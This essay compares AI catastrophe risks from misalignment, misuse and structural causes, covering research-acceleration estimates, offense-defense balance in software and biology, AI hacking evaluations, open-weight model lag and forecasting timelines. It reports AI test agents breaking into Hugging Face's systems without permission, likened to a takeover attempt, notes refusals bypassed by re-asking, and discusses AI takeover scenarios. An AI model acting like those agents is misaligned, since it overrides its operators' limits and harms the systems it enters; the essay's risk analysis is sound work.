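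To apply this to real models, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 tests. They estimate that for acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain has been about 9% per point. Over ten points, that multiplies productivity by about 2.4, compared with the roughly 4 needed. They conclude that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough but appears to be strengthening, and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

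The 9% is a rough calculation based on reported gains in engineers' productivity from AI, which vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the figure at about four times. It also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Writing eight times as much code does not necessarily lead to eight times as many discoveries. Outsiders also cannot easily check a developer's own figures, so the upward trend is more convincing than any one number.

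Even complete automation of AI research might not cause an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good claimed in 1965 that one would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that ideas may become harder to find, or that researchers may run out of something else they need, such as chips. They cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, so even a million AI researchers would have to wait for chips to test their new ideas.

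Progress can also be fast when the result is below the threshold, because companies keep adding staff and chips, which the formula deliberately holds fixed. AI could improve quickly at AI research while changing little else, in which case a leader might pull far ahead before there was much effect on the economy.

### How close the leaders are

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on the research organisation Epoch AI's capabilities index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch counted 17 leading models after it, up to June 2026. The median one led for about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

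These figures are for individual models, and a company's new model can overtake its old one. OpenAI led for more than six months, first with o1-mini for 96 days and then with o1 for another 98. But many gaps are too small to matter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 161.0, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released seven weeks earlier, scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Countries are further apart than the top companies. Qwen3.7-Max, from China's Alibaba, scored 153.2 in May 2026, about what Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months before.

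The index can also miss a developer's lead if its best model is unreleased. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before its public release. A developer planning to seize power would have even more reason to keep its best system out of public rankings.

### Which case the evidence favors

Public evidence suggests several comparable leaders and, less strongly, slow progress. The bottom right cell of the table is therefore the most likely for now, but that alone does not determine the ranking, because a less likely cell may be much more dangerous. In an invented example, fast progress with one leader carries a 20% chance of catastrophe from misalignment, 10% from misuse and 2% from structural risk. With slow progress and many leaders, the chances are 5%, 6% and 10%. The table of combined risks for this example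 leaves out the other two cells.

| Chance of one fast leader | Misalignment | Misuse | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| 25% | 8.8% | 7% | 8% |
| 60% | 14% | 8.4% | 5.2% |

Misalignment ranks above structural risk once the chance of fast progress with one leader reaches about 22%. A forecaster could therefore believe that slow progress with many leaders is three times as likely as fast progress with one, and still rank misalignment first.

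The two parts of the best guess could also be wrong together. If research sped up tenfold, a seven-week lead would equal 70 weeks of progress at the old rate, and today's close race would offer much less protection. Evidence that each point on the index raises research productivity by 15% or more would be a reason to move the best guess towards the top row. There would be reason to move it towards the left column if a developer stayed clearly ahead for a year or stopped releasing its best models, or if a government took control of several leading companies, even ones whose models remained equally good.

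## Whether defense can keep up with attack as AI capabilities spread

When developers are only weeks apart, several companies soon have AI of similar ability, and a few months later the public can often download a model nearly as good. How much this spread adds to the risk from misuse depends on how many people get access and on the offense-defense balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more for a given investment by each.

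In an invented example, 100 people a year attempt an attack and each has a 1% chance of success, so about one attack a year succeeds. A new AI model then doubles each attacker's chance to 2%. If nobody else gets access to the model, defenders can return to one success a year by stopping half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If the model also leads another 900 people to try, each with the same 2% chance, defenders have to stop 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

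*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask if the balance favors attack or defense, because the aim is to push it towards defense either way. That is reasonable advice for policymakers, but ranking the sources of risk still requires an answer, since misuse ranks much lower if defenders can keep up.

### Why more investment can help either side

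Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the amount an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar of defense can change as both sides spend more. Older writing often treated this ratio as fixed, so that if a $3 million attack could just overcome a $1 million defense, a $6 million attack could overcome a $2 million one. But a country that can afford a wall along only half its border gets little protection, because an invader can go around it. With twice the money, it can wall off the whole border.

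They apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program has *N* security flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed:

usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

The table shows the average result for a program with ten flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
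|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

AI that speeds up the search for flaws increases the share that both attackers and defenders find. This helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and then it helps the defender. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will also tend to find the same flaws, which favors the defender because the defender fixes them.

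The formula leaves out new flaws. Programmers keep adding code, so defenders reach the bottom of the table only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. Defenders also have to make the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an attacker who invests something will have the advantage over a company that invests nothing.

Some kinds of defense may never catch up with attack. If a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 90% of the interceptors work, one missile gets through in an attack of 10, and 100 get through in an attack of 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could solve this by firing many more interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

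They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their model suggests why defending against such attacks may be hard. In the model, more investment is sure to favor the defender in the end if certain conditions hold, mainly that a fully defended point is almost completely safe and that the defender can cover every point. The balance could still shift towards defense without these conditions, but there would be less reason to expect it. Vaccines would meet these conditions only if defenders had an effective one for every disease an attacker might choose. Masks and air filters might come closer, since they can work against many airborne germs without anyone knowing in advance which to expect.

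### When publishing knowledge helps defenders

In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics borrowed an argument from computer security, where researchers often publish the flaws they find so that others can fix them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when that argument works.

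How much publishing a discovery helps attackers depends partly on whether the people who might misuse it would have made it anyway, and whether they are able to apply it. Publication makes the most difference to people skilled enough to use an idea but not to discover it. An AI system that explains research and helps carry it out could add many less skilled people to that group. How much publication helps defenders depends partly on whether an effective remedy exists and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

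Defenders do well by these standards in software, where programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. They do much worse in biology. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against and that HIV still has no vaccine. Even the exceptionally fast effort against COVID-19 took about 11 months from when the virus's genetic sequence was published to the start of mass vaccination.

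A delay of that length matters because diseases spread while people prepare. If an outbreak starts with 100 cases and doubles every week, there will be 800 cases by the time a remedy arrives if it takes three weeks, and about 100 million if it takes 20, unless something else has slowed the spread.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only the effects on security and acknowledge that open research has many other benefits.

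A defender with better AI than the attacker may still lose. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example that a very capable model for predicting protein structures might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. One study is weak evidence, but the slowness of vaccines also suggests that attackers have the advantage.

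### How much AI helps novices in a laboratory

AI models now do better than many biologists on written tests. On open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, models perform up to 60% above the level of people with PhDs in the subject, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot experiments, and OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team of virologists on it by April 2025. Experts answered only 21.1% of its text-only questions correctly, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The Beam report cautions that the test measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

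The best evidence on practical help comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modeled how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants could search the internet but not use AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

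The main outcome was whether participants finished the three central tasks. Only four of those with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of those without (6.6%), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Some of the trial's results suggest that AI helped. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so it's also possible that AI made success less likely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

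The low completion rate also made a real effect easy to miss. Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of those with it would finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Participants with AI could use o3, which had matched the virologists on the test, but that score did not mean it could get many novices through the work. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

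The median expert's forecast of a 1.5% yearly risk of an AI-assisted epidemic, described earlier, assumed only that AI matched the virologists. That figure is probably too high for the models of mid-2025, since the trial suggests that they were still far from enabling half of non-experts to synthesize influenza.

The trial cannot show how much later models help. Companies have since released several more capable generations, and people may have become better at using them. The trial also did not include skilled users. A trained biologist can spot a model's mistakes and ask precise questions, so AI might give more help to a biologist who wanted to cause harm than it gave these novices. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case.

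The real task would be harder than the trial in other ways. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so finishing those tasks did not show that a participant could have made a virus alone. But an attacker might work for much longer than eight weeks.

The trial also could not measure how many more people would attempt an attack because of AI, since the researchers recruited and paid every participant. An uplift of 1.4 means that AI multiplies a person's chance of completing a harmful task by 1.4, compared with existing tools. If the number of attackers stayed the same, that would increase successful attacks by only 40%. The increase could be far larger if people who would not have tried without AI came to believe they could succeed.

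### How well models attack simulated networks

AI has made faster measurable progress at hacking. AISI tests models on simulated company networks, where a model must plan and carry out a long attack without human help. One test has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in ability AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. Since the two models come from rival companies, such ability is unlikely to stay with a single developer.

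The simulated networks are easier targets than a well-defended company. They have no staff trying to stop the attack and no defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. Success shows that a model can sustain a long attack on a weak network, but not whether it could break into a power company that was watching for intruders, or how many people would be hurt if it did.

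### Whether AI finds flaws faster than attackers can use them

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, which Anthropic says is almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users.

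The pace increased when Mozilla gained access to Mythos Preview. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credits more capable models and better methods for directing them and filtering out false reports.

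Firefox has clearly moved down in Garfinkel and Dafoe's table, but the number of fixes alone does not show whether it has passed the halfway point. The overlap between independent searches would be better evidence. If two searches each find 100 flaws and 80 of them are the same, the program probably has about 125 flaws in total (100 × 100 ÷ 80). If only 10 are the same, it probably has about 1,000. However, two similar AI models may miss the same flaws, so a large overlap between their findings could make a program look safer than it is.

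Even if defenders find a flaw before attackers do, people who have not installed the fix remain exposed. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft had published the fix that would have prevented it. A fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, though working backwards from a fix to an attack used to take scarce experts weeks.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much faster AI could turn published security fixes into working attacks. Given 18 fixes for one part of Firefox, Mythos Preview turned eight into working attacks in about 12 hours. Users had waited a median of 19 days after a fix was published for the release that contained it. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes the model, and they attacked that part of Firefox outside the full browser. A real attacker would also have to find victims and avoid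 detection.

An independent group has since found something similar with a model that anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases before users could get the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

These results weaken Shevlane and Dafoe's reason for optimism about software, that fixes arrive quickly compared with attacks. Mozilla has responded by issuing small updates about once a week instead of once a month. Hospitals and factories often cannot move that fast, because their equipment may have to stay switched on or may run on old software that only the equipment's manufacturer can change. AI could therefore make browsers safer while making hospitals less safe.

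### How much time safeguards on closed models buy

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, so they can monitor users, block dangerous requests and ban people. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that organizations must register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. These safeguards don't restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run in private. They therefore limit access to dangerous capabilities mainly until an open model catches up.

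AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates this delay by finding which earlier closed model each open model matches. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months before it. On the long simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months before it. The table compares this result with other estimates.

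| Source | What it compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, tests during 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's results suggest that the gap in hacking ability narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's latest figure gives no sign that it has kept narrowing. Even a gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI found that the four-month lag corresponded to about eight points on its capabilities index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. After the jump in April 2026, it was unclear how soon open models would match Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint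 British and American test but was far behind the leading US models at hacking.

Open models come with some safeguards, but these have done little to stop misuse. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. A security consultant told Axios that soon after the release of GLM-5.2, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get around its limits (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

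The Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks so security partners could evaluate the model. That is shorter than the 19 days Firefox users typically waited for a fix, even though Firefox is one of the easiest programs to update.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's ten-flaw example shows what defenders gain from a longer delay. With old tools, each side finds two flaws, and the attacker can use an average of 1.6 that the defender missed. If only the defender gets better AI and finds eight, the attacker's average falls to 0.4. When an equally good open model lets the attacker find eight too, the average returns to 1.6. The delay brings lasting safety only if defenders use it to find nearly all the flaws and get the fixes installed.

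The blogger jyn credits two projects, Glasswing and Daybreak, with using the best American models to find and fix flaws across the industry before open models gained the same abilities. Four to seven months is plenty of time to update a browser but may not be enough to replace the software in a hospital's equipment.

Open models also help defenders who can't get access to closed ones or don't want to share private data with them. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 while defending itself against a 2026 break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a criminal gang can. Delangue's argument is the stronger of the two only for companies with good security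 teams.

AISI warns against applying its results to abilities other than hacking, so the lag between closed and open models could be longer or shorter in biology. If it were also four to seven months, that would be too short to develop and distribute a vaccine, even at the speed of the COVID-19 effort, and defenders would not know which disease to prepare for. If a closed model then gave novices much more help than the models in Hong and colleagues' trial did, an open model could match it before new medical defenses were ready.

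Safeguards would then probably remove less of the risk than experts expected when they forecast AI-assisted epidemics, because company measures against jailbreaks would not restrain people using an open model. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would still work, whichever model the customer used, and so would stockpiling masks. A forecaster has good reason to rank biological misuse lower if they expect governments to have such measures in place before open models can guide a novice through the work, rather than to start on them afterwards.

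## Whether misuse comes first and misalignment becomes larger later

Terrorists may get dangerous help from AI before anyone has built a system that could take over the world. A terrorist can choose the goal, do the laboratory work and hide from the police himself, so he needs AI only to fill the gaps in his knowledge. A takeover would require AI agents that can carry out long plans alone, acquire money and computers, and stop people from switching them off. Several prominent researchers therefore expect misuse to become dangerous sooner and misalignment to become the larger risk later.

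### What Amodei, Bengio and Hinton said

The clearest version of this view is in Amodei's *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), prepared for a US Senate hearing that July. He divided AI risks by when they would arrive. Short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, were already present or about to be. Medium-term risks would arrive in "two to three years", when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, particularly in biology. He gave no date for long-term risks, which would grow as AI systems gained autonomy and might in the extreme case threaten all of humanity. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) quotes him telling the senators that the medium term had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity".

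The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio appeared at the same hearing. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he wrote that people could already use AI to cause harm on purpose, and that loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years". He thought human-level AI might be a few years to two decades away. On this timeline, misaligned AI could become dangerous almost as soon as large-scale misuse does.

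Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, also puts misuse first. In his Nobel *Banquet speech* (2024), he warned that people might use AI to create terrible new viruses "in the near future", and called the loss of control to more intelligent systems a "longer term existential threat". In Zhao's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he said that the risks from bad actors are more urgent, but that he had wanted to warn people about superintelligent AI taking control. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reports that, in a lecture at the university, he treated the existential risks as more serious.

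This evidence supports the claim that misuse comes first better than the claim that misalignment becomes the larger risk later. Amodei and Hinton say that losing control of AI could be worse than near-term misuse, but in these statements neither compares how likely the two are. Hinton gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years, according to Fortune (2026), but that figure combines every route to extinction over the whole period, so it can't show which source is larger or when.

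### What has happened since the hearing

Amodei warned of a substantial risk that in two to three years, meaning between mid-2025 and mid-2026, AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" of making a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial showed that the models available in mid-2025 could not do this for novices. Amodei also warned about computer security, and there he was closer, since the large jump in AI's hacking ability came in April 2026.

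No AI-assisted attack has killed anything close to a million people. This is only weak evidence against Amodei's prediction, which was about what people would be able to do if companies and governments added no safeguards. Anthropic and other companies have since added some.

Bengio's "few years" estimate for loss of control has held up at least as well. In July 2026, three years after the hearing, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without permission. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. He sees two main differences: the agents did not come to see people as obstacles or aim for complete control.

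These differences are large, and the break-in came no closer to a catastrophe than the year's misuse did. But if misuse clearly came first, serious misuse should have been well under way before agents began acting against their operators' wishes. In 2026 both were happening at the same time, on a small scale. Amodei's forecasts have also moved the two risks closer together in time. In 2023 he gave no date for autonomy risks, but in the later essay cited above he expected them shortly after biological ones.

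Christiano now says that an out-of-control group of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He puts the chance of AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he hopes they will do better. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the idea that a government could fall by May 2027 an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom think the extreme risks are a few years away.

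### How the date of the change affects the ranking

Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe every year from 2027. Misalignment carries 0.1% a year until the end of 2029, then 1.5% a year from 2030, when capable autonomous agents come into wide use. Adding up the years gives:

- through 2029, misuse 3 × 0.5% = 1.5%, and misalignment 3 × 0.1% = 0.3%;
- through 2044, misuse 18 × 0.5% = 9%, and misalignment 0.3% + 15 × 1.5% = 22.8%.

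Under these yearly estimates, misuse is five times as likely as misalignment to cause a catastrophe in the next three years, but misalignment is more than twice as likely as misuse to cause one over the next 18. Adding up the yearly risks slightly overstates the totals. Compounding them gives 8.6% for misuse and 20.5% for misalignment through 2044, so misalignment still ranks first over the longer period.

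If the agents arrive in 2042 instead, misalignment has 15 years at 0.1% and three at 1.5%, for a total of 6% by the end of 2044, still below misuse's 9%. Misuse's lead grows by 0.4 points in each year before the agents arrive and shrinks by 1 point in each year after. Misalignment therefore becomes the larger total risk once there have been more than two fifths as many high-risk years as low-risk years.

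This logic may explain why the attendees at the 2026 summit who had the shortest timelines were the keenest on work against misaligned takeover.

### How far apart the timelines are

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply changed its forecast dates for advanced AI in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress. They define this roughly as the point at which an AI company would rather have AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

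The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey of its expert panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that does better than nine out of ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

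The table applies the invented yearly risks to these dates, on the assumption that the risk from misalignment rises in the year after the AI Futures Project's superhuman researcher arrives, or in the same year that the panel's AGI arrives. The risk from misuse totals 1.5% through 2029 and 9% through 2044 in every row.

| Year the risk from misalignment rises | Misalignment through 2029 | Misalignment through 2044 | Year misalignment takes the lead |
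|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 (AI Futures Project) | 3.1% | 25.6% | 2028 |
| 2030 (first example) | 0.3% | 22.8% | 2031 |
| 2039 (panel, 25% chance by then) | 0.3% | 10.2% | 2043 |
| 2042 (later example) | 0.3% | 6% | 2048 |
| 2050 (panel's median) | 0.3% | 1.8% | 2059 |
| 2065 (panel, 75% chance by then) | 0.3% | 1.8% | 2080 |

On the AI Futures Project's dates, misuse leads for a single year. On the panel's median date, it leads for more than three decades.

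A median also leaves out the chance of an early date. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk will probably not rise until after 2044, but gives some chance that it rises in 2030. If that chance is above about 34%, misalignment still ranks first through 2044. The panel's answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (a quarter of 80%), which would be too low.

### Which timelines deserve more trust

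There is good reason to think the panel's dates are too late. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The panel also answered months before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its view.

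That evidence was a report by the research group METR, four of whose researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that AI progress there was about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues had not expected AI to speed up progress this much by November. The chance was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions. Lifland's team then extended the trend in several ways, with results from early 2027 to mid-2028.

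However, Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, so outsiders can't check it. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI published richer data the same month and found only a small acceleration on a similar measure. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts assume. He uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Progress may simply be faster at one company than another.

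The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved back and forth. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that its forecasters pushed them later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, reported only slightly shorter timelines than before. Three months later, Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027 because of one report, and another report could move it back.

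Zvi Mowshowitz's view falls between those of the two groups, but much closer to the AI Futures Project's. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Given the panel's record of underestimating progress, a date in the 2030s or earlier seems more likely than 2050. In the example, if the date is 2039 or earlier, misalignment is a larger risk than misuse by 2044.

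Mowshowitz also points out that "timelines" can refer to different events, such as the arrival of a capable system, the point of no return, a visible takeover, or people's deaths. Suppose AI systems gain irreversible control in 2029 without anyone noticing, a terrorist causes a deadly epidemic in 2031, and the AI systems kill most people in 2036. Misuse comes first if we date each disaster by its deaths, but people lost the chance to prevent the larger disaster in 2029, before the epidemic.

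### Whether the risk from misuse would stay the same

The example keeps the risk from misuse at 0.5% a year even after capable agents arrive. This is doubtful, since people could misuse the agents too. Bengio describes an autonomous system that orders DNA online and hires people who don't realise they are helping to assemble a deadly pathogen. Amodei's long-term category also includes the misuse of highly autonomous systems.

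The coups described earlier are an even clearer case, because a plotter who wants to replace soldiers and officials needs AI that can do their jobs. That AI would have to be about as capable as an AI takeover would require. It is therefore reasonable to say that misuse comes first for terrorism and cyberattacks, but not for seizing power.

If the yearly risk from misuse tripled to 1.5% in 2030, when the risk from misalignment reaches the same level, misuse would total 24% through 2044 and misalignment 22.8%, and misalignment would never catch up. Anyone arguing that misalignment becomes larger later therefore has to show that autonomous agents add more to the risk from misalignment than to the risk from people who control the agents, not just that they make misalignment more dangerous.

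### What an early attack would do to the later risk

Adding up yearly risks also assumes that nobody changes course after a disaster. In his testimony, Amodei proposed compulsory safety tests that would prioritize biological and other weapons but could also measure whether a system can escape control. If a biological attack persuaded a legislature to require such tests, they might also catch misaligned systems and so make misalignment less dangerous. He accepted that strict standards could slow AI development substantially.

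He also argued that the best protection against powerful AI often involves powerful AI, and that if America gave up the technology, it would hand it to its adversaries. A government that had just suffered an attack might find both arguments persuasive. Especially if it blamed a rival state, it could demand better defensive systems immediately, leaving developers less time for testing.

Neither response is certain, and the attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence of how governments would react to mass deaths. According to Mother Jones, outside evaluators such as METR still depended on company policy for access four months after the attack, and binding rules were developing only slowly.

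In the example, the chance of a misuse catastrophe by the end of 2029 is only 1.5%, so its political effects barely change today's forecast. An attack that killed a few thousand people would be more likely and might provoke much the same reaction. Suppose the chance of such an attack by then is 40%. If an attack led to rules that halved the yearly misalignment risk from 2030, the forecast for misalignment through 2044 would fall from 22.8% to 18.3%. If it led to a race that doubled the yearly risk, the forecast would rise to 31.8%, and misalignment would rank first in either case.

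An attack could change which risk is larger by changing when capable agents arrive. If a frightened government sped up their development so that they arrived in 2035 instead of 2042, the total risk from misalignment through 2044 would rise from 6% to 15.8%, exceeding the 9% from misuse. If new rules delayed the agents from 2030 to 2042, misuse would remain the larger risk over that period.

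## How the ranking depends on what counts as severe and whether humanity could recover

If we add up yearly risks, an epidemic that kills a million people and a takeover that kills everyone each count as one catastrophe. Raising the severity threshold can change the ranking, because some sources could easily cause a large disaster but could cause the worst ones only with difficulty. The table gives a plausible way for each source to reach each of five thresholds.

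| Threshold | Misalignment | Misuse | Mistakes | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million deaths | AI takeover, or a failed attempt at one | AI-assisted epidemic | Long power failure in winter | Regional war that neither side wanted |
| A tenth of humanity (about 800 million deaths) | AI takeover | Severe engineered pandemic | Nuclear war after a false warning | Nuclear war between great powers |
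| Collapse of civilization | AI takeover | Several pathogens released together | Nuclear war, then a nuclear winter | Kasirzadeh's chain of disruptions |
| Extinction | Takeover by AI that does not keep people alive | Pathogens, plus a long effort to reach survivors | Very unlikely, except through something like mirror life | Critch's production web |
| Permanent loss of control, with survivors | Takeover by AI that keeps people alive | Human takeover | Very unlikely without another source | Gradual disempowerment |

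Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied how people might survive global disasters, defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's food, water, power, transport, communication and government systems at once, for more than six months.

Humanity could permanently lose control without any of the other four outcomes, since gradual disempowerment could in principle happen without mass deaths. Permanent loss of control belongs at the bottom of the table only if you think it is worse than a collapse people could rebuild from.

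### Christiano's estimates at two thresholds

Paul Christiano's April 2023 estimates show that changing the threshold can change which category of risk ranks first. They cover the ten years after developers build AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete.

| Outcome | AI takeover | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most humans die | 11 points | 9 points | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future | 22 points | 24 points | 46% |

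AI takeover accounts for 55% of the risk that most humans die, but only 48% of the risk of an irreversibly bad future. The broader definition adds 11 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe from takeover, because it includes cases in which AI systems seize power and most people survive. It adds 15 points to the probability from other causes, because it includes failures such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, or people driving themselves crazy with new technology.

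Takeover falls from first place only because the table groups everything else together, and it is still the largest single category. The two-point gap in the second row means very little, because Christiano claimed only half a significant figure of precision. He wrote that he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after without having learned anything new. Only his guess of a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over had much to do with his job, and he advised against deferring even to that.

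One commenter doubted that every dystopia belongs in the second row. A dictator whom AI kept in power for a thousand years might eventually change his mind or lose control, and humanity could still have a very good future. Moving such cases out of the row would reduce the 15 points and could make takeover rank first again.

### What it would take to kill everyone

In 2025, the research organisation RAND published a study of whether an AI system that was trying to kill everyone could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed for AI to wipe them out.

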